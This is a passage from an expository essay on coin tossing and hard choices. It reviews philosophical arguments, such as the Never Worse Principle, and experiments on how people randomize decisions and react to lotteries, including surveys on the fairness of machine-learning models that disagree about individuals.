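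The opposing argument compares what the two boxes hold under each outcome of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the larger box holds skiing and $20, and the regular box holds the beach. If it landed tails, the larger box holds the beach and $20, and the regular box holds skiing. You don't prefer the larger box's contents in either case, so you already know that you don't prefer them, even without knowing how the coin landed. Doody calls the principle behind this argument the Never Worse Principle, which says that if one option never turns out worse than another, rationality doesn't require you to prefer the other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a similar principle, as does Schoenfield.

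Rabinowicz answers by looking at how a person might permissibly rank the prizes. One such ranking, from best to worst, is skiing with $20, skiing, the beach with $20, and the beach. If the coin landed heads, the larger box is better by the full distance between the top and bottom prizes. If it landed tails, the regular box is better, but only by the distance between the two middle prizes. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the larger box is better overall on this ranking. The same is true on every complete ranking in which $20 makes each holiday better, though the reasons differ between rankings.

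This argument works only if the odds are equal or nearly equal. Suppose skiing is worth $500 more than the beach on one permissible scale and $500 less on another. If the probability of heads is *h*, the larger box is worth 20 + 500(2*h* − 1) dollars more than the regular box on the first scale and 20 − 500(2*h* − 1) dollars more on the second. Both figures are positive only when *h* is between 0.48 and 0.52. With a more biased coin, the boxes are unranked even though one contains extra money.

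Rabinowicz also leaves one kind of case unsolved. In it, one of your parents is going to die painfully, and you are not permitted to prefer either death or to be indifferent between them, so there are no permissible complete rankings to consult. It still seems that swapping the outcomes assigned to heads and tails should make no difference. But it also seems that two lotteries must be incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable however the coin lands. These claims cannot both be true, and Rabinowicz calls this "a paradox I do not know how to resolve".

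Doody adds a harder case for those who take the $20. You can pay $2.50 for the larger box, or you can roll a die. If you roll a one, you get the regular box, and otherwise the larger box free. Either way, you have an even chance of each holiday. Paying leaves you $17.50 for certain, while rolling leaves you $20 five times in six, or about $16.67 on average. If you look only at the prospects, and each extra dollar is worth the same to you, you have to pay. Yet rolling never leaves you with something worse than paying would have, and five times in six it leaves you $2.50 better off.

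Defenders of the Never Worse Principle can let you roll the die, but their theory, like their opponents', has a serious drawback. Doody thinks they should give up the principle that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z, and giving it up exposes them to money pumps of their own.

### What the puzzle implies for a choice of career

The two answers differ over whether tossing a coin makes a hard choice easier. If only prospects matter, "heads for law, tails for art" is exactly as good as "heads for art, tails for law", and you can pick either. On the opposing view, the two arrangements are unranked, because however the coin lands, one gives you law and the other gives you art. Deciding which career goes with heads is then as hard as the original choice. You can still pick an arrangement arbitrarily, but you could have picked a career that way without tossing a coin.

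They also differ over the design job. The coin scores higher than design on both scales, but neither of the careers it could select is better than design. The Never Worse Principle implies that nobody has to prefer the coin. To show that the coin is better, you have to assume that prospects can outweigh a comparison of the actual results and that averaging the scores makes sense. Preferring the coin to law and art as well requires the worst-score rule, with scales that share a unit and a zero point.

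A single coin toss between law and art needs much less. Both sides can permit it, because whichever career the coin selects is not worse than the one you gave up. If new offers keep arriving and you toss again each time, you also need a way to avoid accepting a worse version of an offer you turned down.

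## Experiments on coin flips in people's own choices

Decision theory can permit a single coin toss between law and art, but people may still reject one. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Schaber claimed that we toss a coin without hesitation between two exactly equal options but find it inappropriate when the options are only roughly equal. Schaber was describing what people think, whereas Chang holds that people should not let a coin settle such choices. He relied on his own sense of the cases. Reuter and Messerli (2017) tested his claim in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*.

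### Drinks, events and courses of study

A choice that is hard for one person can be easy for another, so Reuter and Messerli let participants supply their own. They recruited 146 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each at random to drinks, events or courses of study. People in the last group, for example, named two courses that they could not rank as better or worse. They then imagined a 5 per cent discount on one of them. If the discounted course now seemed better, Reuter and Messerli took the original pair to be equally good and called it a simple case. If it still seemed neither better nor worse, they counted the choice as hard. Finally, everyone said whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide between the original two.

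| Choice between two | Simple case: coin appropriate | Hard case: coin appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Courses of study | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

None of the three differences between simple and hard cases is statistically significant. Reuter and Messerli repeated the study with the coin question before the discount question, in case the discount had influenced the answers, and again found no significant difference. One participant who accepted a coin for a hard choice explained, "Since there is no better option, randomly choosing would suffice." Another objected that courses decide your future, which you can't leave to luck.

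Across all rows, 65 per cent of people with a simple case accepted the coin, compared with 58 per cent of people with a hard one. The groups are so small that the true gap could plausibly be more than 20 percentage points, or people with a hard case could be slightly more likely to accept. The study shows that many people accept a coin for choices of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the hardness of the choice makes no difference.

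The discount was also a flawed way to sort people, because the small-improvement test works only if the person regards the improvement as an improvement. In a companion study with 151 participants, Reuter and Messerli asked those with a hard choice whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. For drinks, 6 of 21 said yes, as did 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. In total, 26 of the 151 participants gave all the answers that the test requires.

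When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only whether they preferred a cheaper cup of the same coffee, between 85 and 91 per cent did. They suggest that people who had just dismissed the discount as too small to matter went on ignoring it. If so, many people in the "hard" drinks group may have considered their two drinks roughly equal, and their acceptance of a coin is weak evidence of how people treat options they cannot rank. The choice between courses is a better test because most people in that group did value the discount. Opinion there on using a coin was almost evenly split.

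### One year abroad or twenty-five

Reuter and Messerli also varied the stakes. They asked 161 people to name two countries, neither of which seemed a better place to live than the other. Of the 83 who imagined moving for one year, 62 (74.7 per cent) thought a coin flip would be an appropriate way to choose. Of the 78 who imagined moving for 25 years, 39 (50 per cent) did. Chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

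These percentages cover everyone in each group, including people who did not find the choice hard. When one country came with an extra dollar a week, only 39 people in the one-year group and 42 in the 25-year group still found neither country better. The comparison therefore shows that people are warier of flipping a coin when more depends on the result, whether or not they can rank the options.

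Reuter and Messerli use this against Chang. They argue that if people need to put themselves behind a decision, the need seems to come from the importance of the decision rather than from how the options compare. But Chang allows low stakes as an outside reason for tossing a coin, so she too would expect people to accept it more readily for a one-year move than for a 25-year one. And half of the people who imagined the longer move rejected the coin, so her view is not unusual.

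The choices in these studies were hypothetical. Reuter and Messerli acknowledge that a proper test would give people the consequences of their choices, which is easy with coffee and tea but hardly possible with emigration. People can also judge a coin flip appropriate without committing themselves to follow the result.

### Paying for a coin

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between monetary lotteries presented in pairs. The students knew that one of their answers, drawn at random, would be paid out. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better. In four others, which the paper calls hard, neither was obviously better. In one hard pair, for example, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying $1.90 and a 25% chance of paying $3.85, while the second was equally likely to pay $0.80 or $4.70. The first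 is safer, but the second pays more on average.

In one part of the experiment, the students answered each question three times in a row, having been told in advance about the repetition. On at least one question, almost always a hard one, 71 per cent changed their answer, which a student with a firm preference would not do. Because at most one answer could count, choosing the first lottery twice and the second once is like entering a draw that favours the first by two to one. The students don't seem to have reconsidered the question each time. Their first answer to a hard question took a median of seven seconds, and the next two took about two seconds each, roughly the time needed to move the mouse.

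In another part of the experiment, the students could pay five cents to have a simulated coin choose for them. Only 29 per cent ever did, but paying for the coin is better evidence of a wish to randomize than changing an answer. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries might change their answer arbitrarily, but they have no reason to pay for a coin.

Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students why they had changed their answers. Of the 52 whose explanations could be classified reliably, 41 had changed them deliberately and one reported being indifferent. About 70 per cent of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. Roughly one in ten wanted to hand over the decision.

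Hedging is a strange reason to give here, because a student who is paid for only one answer cannot make up for losses on one choice with gains on another, as an investor with several shares can. One student hoped to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", which sounds like a mistake about probability. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which mixing makes sense. A person has several ways of valuing money, works out what sure sum a lottery is worth under each of them, and judges the lottery by the lowest sum. This is a version of the rule of maximizing the worst score, under which a coin flip between law and art came out ahead of both careers. On this model, the students were hedging between their own ways of valuing money. The model also explains why they so rarely mixed on easy questions, where all of these valuations favour the same lottery.

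When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology a single hard question with prizes ten times as large, half still changed their answer. Students also switched on questions that did not involve lotteries. Of 47 students who chose between receiving more money now and receiving more in total two weeks later, 34 per cent switched. Another 57 students chose between $13 each for three people and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third, and 42 per cent switched. This last question is more like a hard choice, because the chooser must weigh equality against a larger total and their own gain.

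Agranov and Ortoleva point out that someone whose preferences shift from one moment to the next would also give different answers, so the switching does not prove that people were randomizing on purpose. Shifting preferences do not explain as easily why people paid for the coin, because at any moment such a person would prefer one of the lotteries.

### Unable to rank, or fond of mixing

A student might pay for a coin flip because they cannot rank the two lotteries, or because they can rank all the options and prefer the flip to either lottery. Most experiments on randomizing do not distinguish between these explanations.

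The range over which people randomize helps to exclude indifference. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) held one option fixed and varied the other, as when a person compares different sure sums with an even chance of $20 or nothing. Most participants chose to randomize in most of the questions, and over a wide range of values. Someone who is indifferent between $8 and the gamble should prefer $9 to the gamble. A person who randomizes at both amounts shows the small-improvement pattern in behaviour, but so would a person who simply prefers the coin flip to either option.

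Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for evidence of options that people cannot rank. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in a proportion that nobody in the room knew. Urn A also held 100 balls, in a known proportion that shifted by five balls per question, from all red to all black over 21 questions. For each question, participants picked an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

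Suppose you think Urn B probably contains 45 winning balls. You should prefer Urn A whenever it has more than 45 and Urn B whenever Urn A has fewer, so you have a reason to use the random device at most once. Now suppose you cannot settle on an estimate and consider anything from 32 to 58 reasonable. When Urn A has 45 winning balls, it is better than Urn B on some of these estimates and worse on others. The same is true when it has 50, although 50 is plainly better than 45. You might therefore use the device in all five questions where Urn A has from 35 to 55 winning balls.

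About half of the participants chose the device more than once. They hardly ever did so when the alternative to the risky urn was a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In 2015, Cettolin and Riedl concluded that these participants had incomplete preferences, meaning that they could not rank some of the options. They later added an experiment to distinguish this from a liking for random choice, and reported the results in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). About half of the participants who had repeatedly chosen the device behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If both experiments are representative, only about a quarter of all participants used the device in a way that points clearly to incomplete preferences.

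Even that quarter may not have faced a hard choice in Raz and Chang's sense. They didn't know how many red balls were in Urn B, and one look inside would have ended the difficulty. The experiment is therefore closer to a choice between two unfamiliar careers than to a choice between two that the person knows well. The third option was also worded "I am indifferent between the two urns", so anyone who could not compare the urns had to declare indifference to get the random device.

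Results from newer experiments differ on how often people randomize because they cannot rank the options. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a payment scheme under which some choices are incompatible with broad classes of complete preferences. They found that people often make such choices, and identified indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences as three sources of deliberate randomizing. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney found that incomplete preferences account for only a small proportion of cases, and that the main explanation is stochastic choice, the tendency to answer the same question differently on different occasions. Willingness to use a coin is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that someone cannot rank the options.

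### Two lists of universities

People may also randomize in a decision as important as where to study. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, examined applications to the German clearinghouse that assigns places in medicine and related subjects. Applicants submitted a separate ranking of up to six universities for each admission procedure. The first procedure admitted people with excellent school grades. Those it did not place could still be admitted under a later procedure, in which universities applied their own criteria. An applicant who ranked Munich first on one list and Heidelberg first on the other left the outcome to the admission system, much as if they had tossed a coin.

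Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64 per cent submitted lists that differed. Many had good reasons. The first procedure penalized people who ranked a university that was out of their reach, so leaving it out could help them. Submitting a short list and waiting for the later procedure could also help. Dwenger and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who might have had a tactical motive and everyone for whom one of the lists was unlikely to matter. Of the remaining 8,508, about 14 per cent still submitted lists that contradicted each other, and 6 per cent contradicted themselves about their first choice.

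Contradictory lists appear to have reduced applicants' chances of getting the university at the top of their later list. Of the 757 such applicants whose final places were known, 66 per cent received that university, but 87 per cent would have received it if they had submitted the later list for both procedures. Counting this as a loss assumes that the later list showed what they really wanted. Someone who could not rank Munich and Heidelberg might honestly put Munich first on one list and Heidelberg first on the other, and a place at either would be no worse than a place at the other.

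Dwenger and colleagues attribute such behaviour to what they call responsibility aversion. If you choose between two universities and yours disappoints you, you may blame yourself for not choosing the other, but if you let a random draw decide, you can blame the draw. A person who dislikes being responsible may therefore prefer a draw even to the option they like better. They should still give that option the better odds, which would distinguish them from people who answer carelessly.

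Dwenger and colleagues offered 69 Berlin students a choice between a €14 Starbucks voucher with a €10 Amazon voucher, and a single €19 Starbucks voucher. The students chose twice, with a 60 per cent chance that their first answer would count and a 40 per cent chance that their second would. Twenty-eight per cent gave two different answers. In a separate group that chose only once, 81 per cent took the combined vouchers, compared with 64 per cent of the first group in their second answer. Carelessness alone would not explain why people chose the popular prize less often when they had already had a chance to choose it.

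In a second experiment, students could choose either of two vouchers or either of two lotteries between them, and 53 per cent chose a lottery. This is less convincing than it looks, because students who ticked one of the four boxes at random would have chosen a lottery half of the time.

The 2014 paper concedes that experiments with vouchers cannot show why applicants leave their choice of university to chance. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, add a survey of applicants, which they interpret as confirming that applicants chose random allocation intentionally. The survey makes confusion about a complicated form a less likely explanation, but it does not establish whether applicants were unable to rank the universities or had a favourite and preferred not to be responsible for choosing it.

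### Levitt's coin toss

The economist Steven Levitt studied what happens after people toss a coin over a major decision. *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), NBER's summary of its working paper, describes how he used his website to invite people who could not make up their minds. Some were considering a divorce and others a new hair colour. Visitors tossed a virtual coin, with heads recommending a change and tails the status quo. Pocket's *An Economist's Rule for Making Tough Life Decisions* puts the number of tosses at about 20,000. Participants did not have to follow the result, and Levitt surveyed them after two months and six months.

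In *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), people who were struggling with a decision tossed a coin, and heads meant they should make a change. People who made a big change reported being happier two and six months later. This does not show that the change made them happier, because people whose prospects were already improving may have been more willing to quit a job or end a relationship. The toss helps to solve this problem, since chance alone decided who got heads. People who got heads were much more likely to make a change than people who got tails, and they were happier six months later.

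Since many people ignored the coin, the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups understates what a change did for those who followed it. Let *H* and *T* be the average happiness of the two groups, and let *h* and *t* be the shares of each group that made a change. The usual estimate of the effect of changing, for people whom the coin swayed, is

(*H* − *T*) / (*h* − *t*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of the heads group and 40 per cent of the tails group made a change, and that the heads group was happier by 0.2 points on average. The coin then changed the decisions of a fifth of the people, and making a change left those people happier by one point on average.

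This estimate assumes that the toss affected happiness only by causing people to change or not, which might be false. Someone who leaves a job after getting heads may feel that the coin endorsed the decision, while someone who leaves after getting tails may worry about having defied it. If people who followed the coin and regretted it were less likely to answer the follow-up surveys, the remaining heads group would also look happier than it should. Happiness was also self-reported, and a person who has just ended a marriage has a motive to say that it was for the best.

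The participants are also not typical of people with hard choices. They had visited a well-known economist's website and were willing to toss a coin over major decisions in their lives. Many of them may have already wanted to leave and needed a push. The findings may not apply to people who would never consider tossing a coin.

If the results hold up, they are an argument against tossing a coin. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a release from the journal's publisher, explains that under standard theory, people who are torn between two options should end up equally happy on average with either. Levitt found instead that change was better, and he recommends choosing it whenever you cannot decide. If changing is better than staying by an average of *d*, a person who follows a fair coin gains only ½*d* on average, while a person who always changes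 gains *d*. The coin helped because the group had been too cautious, and it led half of them to change.

This suggests that ignorance explains why some choices feel so evenly balanced. But an average over thousands of people does not show which option was better for any one of them, and happiness is only one part of what makes a career or a marriage good. Levitt's rule also does not apply to a school leaver choosing between law and art, since neither is the status quo.

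### Finding out what you want

A person can also toss a coin without intending to follow the result. *How tossing coins can help*, an article in the University of Basel's magazine Uni Nova, describes a lawyer with offers from two firms. The larger firm offered better pay and prospects, and the smaller one offered flexible hours. Lists of pros and cons had not helped, so he tossed a coin, and it came up for the larger firm. The result made him so uncomfortable that he joined the smaller one.

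The Basel social psychologists Mariela Jaffé, Leonie Reutner, Maria Douneva and Rainer Greifeneder have studied this use of a coin. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* distinguishes using a coin as a decider, where the person follows the result, from using it as a catalyst, where the result brings out the person's feelings about the options. A coin used as a catalyst doesn't have to be fair. The lawyer would have learned just as much from a coin that always landed on the larger firm, as long as he didn't know it was rigged.

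Most objections to coins do not apply when the toss is only a catalyst for the decision. The lawyer's coin settled nothing, so Chang's ban on settling the choice by coin does not cover it. It is also consistent with Raz's view that taking the option you don't want is irrational, because the toss might be how you discover what you want. If so, the options may never have been unranked from the person's point of view, because they may already have had a preference that they didn't discover by listing pros and cons.

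It is less certain that the feeling was there before the toss. Someone with a hidden preference for the smaller firm should be relieved by one result and disappointed by the other. But someone who merely minds losing an option might be disappointed by either result, because each rules out a good option. The lawyer saw only one result, so his reaction fits either explanation. An experimenter could separate the explanations by randomly assigning the results to a large group and comparing reactions. A person who has already tossed a coin can do something similar by imagining that it had landed the other way.

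*Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?*, from the same group of researchers, reports that a coin flip also reduces people's need for further information before they decide. This effect is welcome for the lawyer, who had already weighed everything he could think of. The danger is that someone who has not yet asked either firm about its working hours may stop looking, even though the toss provides no information about the jobs.

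## How people react to lotteries and randomized machine decisions

Unlike someone who tosses a coin over their own career, the people in most lotteries don't choose to hold the draw, and they often resent having to accept the result. In 2008 the English city of Brighton and Hove began to use lots to break ties between children applying to the same school. Michael Gove, then an opposition politician, asked on the BBC whether parents wanted their children's fate to depend on "the spin of the roulette wheel or the roll of the dice" (Bouacida and Foucart, *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems*, 2020). In 2009 French-speaking Belgium tried to fill oversubscribed secondary schools by lot. Critics called this the "lottery law", and it lasted only a year.

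These episodes don't show why people object. A parent may dislike chance itself, or may expect to do better under another rule. Experiments can separate these two reasons.

### One bed and two patients

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, reported ten experiments with students in the Netherlands. Most of the experiments used a story in which a 32-year-old man causes a collision that critically injures him and a 69-year-old woman. Both will die without intensive care, and the hospital has only one free unit. One doctor wants to save the woman because the accident was not her fault. Another wants to save the man because he has more years ahead of him. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

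In the first experiment, some participants were asked only which doctor they agreed with, and 59 per cent sided with the third. The other participants had to decide what to do after the third doctor suggested a coin flip, and 17 per cent chose the coin. Keren and Teigen repeated this comparison with other stories.

| Decision | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
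| Intensive care: fairest action | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Who is first author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or jazz concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap is large in the three medical cases. In the other two it is small enough to be due to chance, so people seem to object less to a coin when little depends on it. Reducing the danger did not make people more likely to choose the coin. In one version the hospital had a new unit with an 80 per cent chance of survival and an old one with a 40 per cent chance, so the loser was no longer certain to die. Only 29 per cent of participants chose the coin, compared with 31 per cent of a group that read about a single unit.

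Keren and Teigen call the gap an inconsistency between judgment and choice, but it need not be irrational. On Elster's view, a person who finds the reasons equally strong may either toss a coin or just pick. Most participants would rather pick. But in the first experiment, 31 people chose to save the man and 17 the woman, so a hospital that relied on such picks would probably have given the man a better chance. A coin toss would have given both patients the same chance, which is the main argument for using one when two people have equal claims.

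Some participants may have rejected the coin because they hoped for a better argument. Among those who read the usual version of the story, 23 per cent accepted the coin. When the story stressed that neither doctor would give way, 48 per cent accepted it, and when the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea, 40 per cent accepted it.

Another experiment removed the arguments for choosing either patient by making both middle-aged women and leaving out who caused the accident. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 on average, no higher than the 3.3 that others gave it for the original pair. But people who had just read about the original pair gave it 5.5 for the two women. Apparently, people noticed that there was no reason to favor either woman only after reading about patients who differed in relevant ways.

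### A random device, but not a coin

The paper's subtitle calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but participants considered them fair only in comparison with other ways of leaving the decision to chance. Keren and Teigen asked people to suppose that the doctors had already decided to use a random procedure, and offered them a coin toss, a blind draw of names, a random choice of room number, or asking a nurse to decide. Participants ranked the coin fairest more often than any other procedure. But when participants rated the fairness of tossing a coin on its own, they gave it only about 3 out of 10.

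Only 10 per cent thought that asking the nurse was the most random of the four procedures, yet 29 per cent preferred it to the other three. Keren and Teigen suggest that people expect a decision to come with reasons and with somebody who can answer for it, and a nurse can at least answer for the decision.

Wording also affects whether people choose a lottery. In one experiment, participants could save the woman, save the man, or choose a third option, which the researchers described in three ways. Thirty per cent chose it when it was to toss a coin, 67 per cent when it was to use "a random device", and 78 per cent when it was to give both victims an equal chance of being saved, though all three describe much the same procedure. Keren and Teigen argue that abstract wording draws attention to the aim of equal treatment, while the word "coin" draws attention to the act of tossing one over somebody's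 life. Some people may also have endorsed an equal chance without realizing that it would require a draw.

People found the coin more acceptable when they had reason to suspect bias. In the last experiment, some participants learned that the doctor allocating the kidney was a distant relative of one of the patients. They gave the coin an average rating of 5.5, compared with 3.7 among those who had not learned this. This fits Stone's argument that lotteries are useful for keeping bad reasons out of decisions. Still, participants who knew of the family connection found the coin only about as acceptable as letting the doctor choose.

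### Paying people to choose a procedure

Keren and Teigen's participants imagined decisions about strangers and had nothing at stake, whereas Bouacida and Foucart paid people based on the outcome of the procedure they chose. In their first experiment, 197 people recruited online wrote down five moves of rock-paper-scissors. They could then try to win $1.40 either by playing those moves against the recorded moves of a randomly drawn player or by letting a computer toss a fair coin. Two thirds chose the game.

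Overconfidence does not explain this, because Bouacida and Foucart told about half of the participants their exact odds in the game, and these participants chose it just as often as the others. Even among those who learned that their chance of winning was below 50 per cent, 58 per cent chose the game. No set of moves had less than a 44.8 per cent chance of winning, so choosing the game over the coin cost them at most about seven cents on average.

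A second experiment, with 89 people, replaced the coin toss with a guessing game. Participants predicted five heads or tails and won if at least three matched the computer's random draws. Their chance of winning was 50 per cent whatever they guessed, so the game was still a lottery, but one that gave them something to do. This time, 58 per cent chose the lottery and 42 per cent chose rock-paper-scissors. The size of the shift is uncertain because the groups were small and the second group played for only 40 cents. But a much larger study supports the idea that people mind a lottery less when they take part in it.

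For *Rituals of Reason*, the same economists divided 1,324 people into groups, in which half of the members would receive $1.60. Each group voted on how to choose the winners. One option was always a lottery, in which people won if they had the right sequence of odd and even digits for the next day's state lottery. The alternative was one of three procedures:

- a tournament of rock-paper-scissors;
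- guessing which painting in each of five pairs one of the experimenters preferred;
- an obscure algorithm that ranked people by the digits in a time of day.

Nobody could foresee the results of any of them. What people believed about their own chances had no correlation with how well they did.

Rock-paper-scissors won 62 per cent of the votes against the lottery and the paintings won 60 per cent, but the algorithm won only 43 per cent. So people preferred a procedure to the lottery when it looked as though skill or judgment might matter, which is roughly what Elster meant by the rituals of reason. Letting people choose their own digits raised the lottery's share of the vote from 39 to 50 per cent, although this did not affect the odds.

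In an extra version of the experiment, rock-paper-scissors remained as popular as before even though participants learned, after choosing their moves, that the prizes would go to the worst half of the players. Either people valued the contest more than its connection with merit, or many of them overlooked the unusual rule, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

A second experiment in 2023, with 577 US residents, found a stronger aversion to the lottery. According to the report on it for *Rituals of Reason*, 78 per cent chose rock-paper-scissors over the lottery and 56 per cent chose the obscure algorithm over it, which the researchers had not expected. It is therefore still unclear whether people dislike lotteries as such or only when the alternative looks more reasonable. The abstract of the 2025 journal version describes a general aversion that is particularly strong when the alternative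 resembles a contest of merit.

The 2023 participants also said how much money they would need to switch to the other procedure. Only 18 would have switched for nothing, and the average demand was between $1.30 and $1.45. This is surprisingly high, since both procedures gave an even chance of winning $2, which is worth about $1. Some participants may have misread the question as asking what they would accept instead of the prize. If so, the amounts overstate how strongly they felt, but their choices of procedure are not affected.

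### Research grants by lot

Research funding is well suited to a lottery. Expert panels spend a lot of time ranking proposals of similar quality, and their conclusions are about as good as random, according to several studies cited in *Rituals of Reason*. A draw among the good proposals, perhaps with a few outstanding ones funded outright, would save the time spent ranking similar proposals.

Research funders were slow to accept lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its Explorer grants since 2013, and in 2021 Bouacida and Foucart could name only one other funder that used them, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. The British Academy has since used lotteries too.

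The experiment with the paintings was partly a model of peer review. Who won depended on another person's taste, much as a proposal's success may depend on which reviewers happen to read it. Six in ten people preferred this method to an open lottery with the same chance of winning. If scientists react similarly, many applicants will prefer a panel even after learning that its verdicts on middling proposals are no more predictable than a lottery.

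A grant lottery differs from the experiment in ways that could make it more popular. It usually takes place after experts have removed the weak proposals, so the losers know that their work passed this screening. It can also save applicants and reviewers weeks of work, whereas the procedures in the experiment took only a few minutes. A funder can also explain that its reviewers could not agree, and information of this kind doubled support for the coin among Keren and Teigen's students.

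Lotteries often survive where the people in them have little say over the rules. Foreigners who enter the American green card lottery cannot vote in the United States, and officials who allocate social housing by lot are unlikely to apply for it themselves. But researchers review each other's proposals and advise funders, so they can more easily block a grant lottery they dislike.

### When two models disagree about a person

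Software can make arbitrary decisions without anyone intending it to. Two hiring models can be equally accurate overall but give different recommendations about whether to interview a particular applicant. Computer scientists call this multiplicity. By one estimate, 44 per cent of predictions in a well-known American dataset on whether defendants will reoffend could change depending on which of several similarly accurate linear models made them.

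Jain and colleagues, who proposed the lotteries near the cut-off described earlier, want to use chance in cases like this. For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the public and analysed answers from 358 adults in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant read an explanation of multiplicity and then considered one of eight uses of AI. Four had high stakes: detecting tumours in scans, giving patients a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation, and selecting taxpayers for an audit. The other four were upgrading airline passengers, moving passengers off a full flight, giving customers early access to a shopping app, and deleting fake reviews.

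Participants first rated how fair the system was. They then learned that a second model was equally good but gave different results for some people, and rated the system again. The average fairness rating did not change. Participants became slightly less confident that the system would make good and fair decisions, but slightly more comfortable with using it at all.

Participants cared much more about what should happen when the models disagreed. Meyer and colleagues asked each participant to choose the better method in each of eight pairs. Some methods added a small cost, such as $5 to the price of a ticket. A method that people neither liked nor disliked would win about half of its comparisons.

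| When the two models disagree | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the first model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 28% |

Choosing at random did worst, although the gap between it and automatically giving the person the worse outcome could be statistical noise. Before seeing any of these methods, participants had answered an open question about what to do. Of the 358, 244 mentioned a human decision and 10 mentioned chance. Five of the 10 were considering flight upgrades, and nobody suggested chance for tumours, care plans or job probation.

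These results are weaker evidence against lotteries than they seem. If two models disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, one of them is wrong, so this is not a case of options that cannot be ranked. The sensible response is to examine the scan again. Tossing a coin over whether to order more tests could leave a cancer untreated. Airline upgrades are a better case for a lottery, because the number of seats is fixed and two passengers may have equally good claims to one.

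The survey's wording also favored human experts. It described each model as good because it usually agreed with doctors, managers or other experts. Participants who handed a disputed case to an expert were therefore turning to the standard used to judge both models. The descriptions did not mention that experts may disagree with each other as much as the models do.

It is more puzzling that people considerably preferred keeping the first model to choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically alike for somebody who faces the system once and does not know what it will decide. Over many decisions they do differ, and on Jain and colleagues' argument chance is better, because a single model used by every employer rejects the same applicants each time. Participants who thought about one decision by one organization had no particular reason to consider this.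 They may also have felt that a model that always gives the same answer is easier to hold to account.

Stakes mattered here too, but less clearly than in the Dutch experiments. People chose the human expert more often when the stakes were high. When the stakes were low, they chose chance in about eight percentage points more of the comparisons that included it, but this difference was not significant after Meyer and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They chose chance about eleven points more often when the decision handed out a benefit rather than a penalty, a slightly larger difference.

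### Tutors for some of the pupils

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compared an algorithm directly with a lottery. In November 2021 they surveyed a nationally representative sample in the United States, including 4,378 people who were or had been parents. Participants read about a school district that wanted to give tutors to pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic but could not afford one for everybody. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which pupils would have to repeat a year. Johnson and Zhang told each participant that the algorithm would replace one of four older methods, chosen at random: a school counsellor's judgment, requests from parents, a simple rule, or a weighted lottery.

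Among parents who compared the lottery with the algorithm, 81 per cent thought the algorithm was fairer. The figure was 61 per cent when the alternative was the simple rule, and about 55 per cent when it was the counsellor or parents' requests. When the alternative was parents' requests, 70 per cent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm was fairer, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Opinions on the lottery hardly differed by education or politics.

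The parents' explanations were mostly about need. One wrote that a lottery "may miss a student that really needs it", and another that it might give a tutor to a pupil who didn't need one. This objection is reasonable when there are good reasons to prefer some pupils to others. It applies even to a weighted lottery, because better odds do not guarantee a tutor to the pupil who needs one most. The survey did not include a case with two pupils whom nobody could rank, where the objection would be much weaker.

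Participants then learned that the algorithm was biased. It had no records from previous schools, so it wrongly rated pupils who had moved often, many of them from poorer families, as having little need. When they were asked again which method the district should use, most of the parents who had first thought the algorithm fairer turned against it. Parents with low incomes or little education did so most often. As with the doctor who was related to a patient, learning of a bias made people more willing to accept an alternative, which for some of these parents was the lottery.

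In the two American surveys, Meyer and colleagues' participants strongly favoured human experts, while small majorities of the parents Johnson and Zhang surveyed thought an algorithm fairer than a counsellor. The wider evidence is closer to Meyer and colleagues' result. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports that strong majorities in all six countries studied preferred human decision-makers across ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. Preferences evidently depend heavily on the setting. In both American surveys, though, chance came last or nearly last, whether people compared it with a person or with a program.

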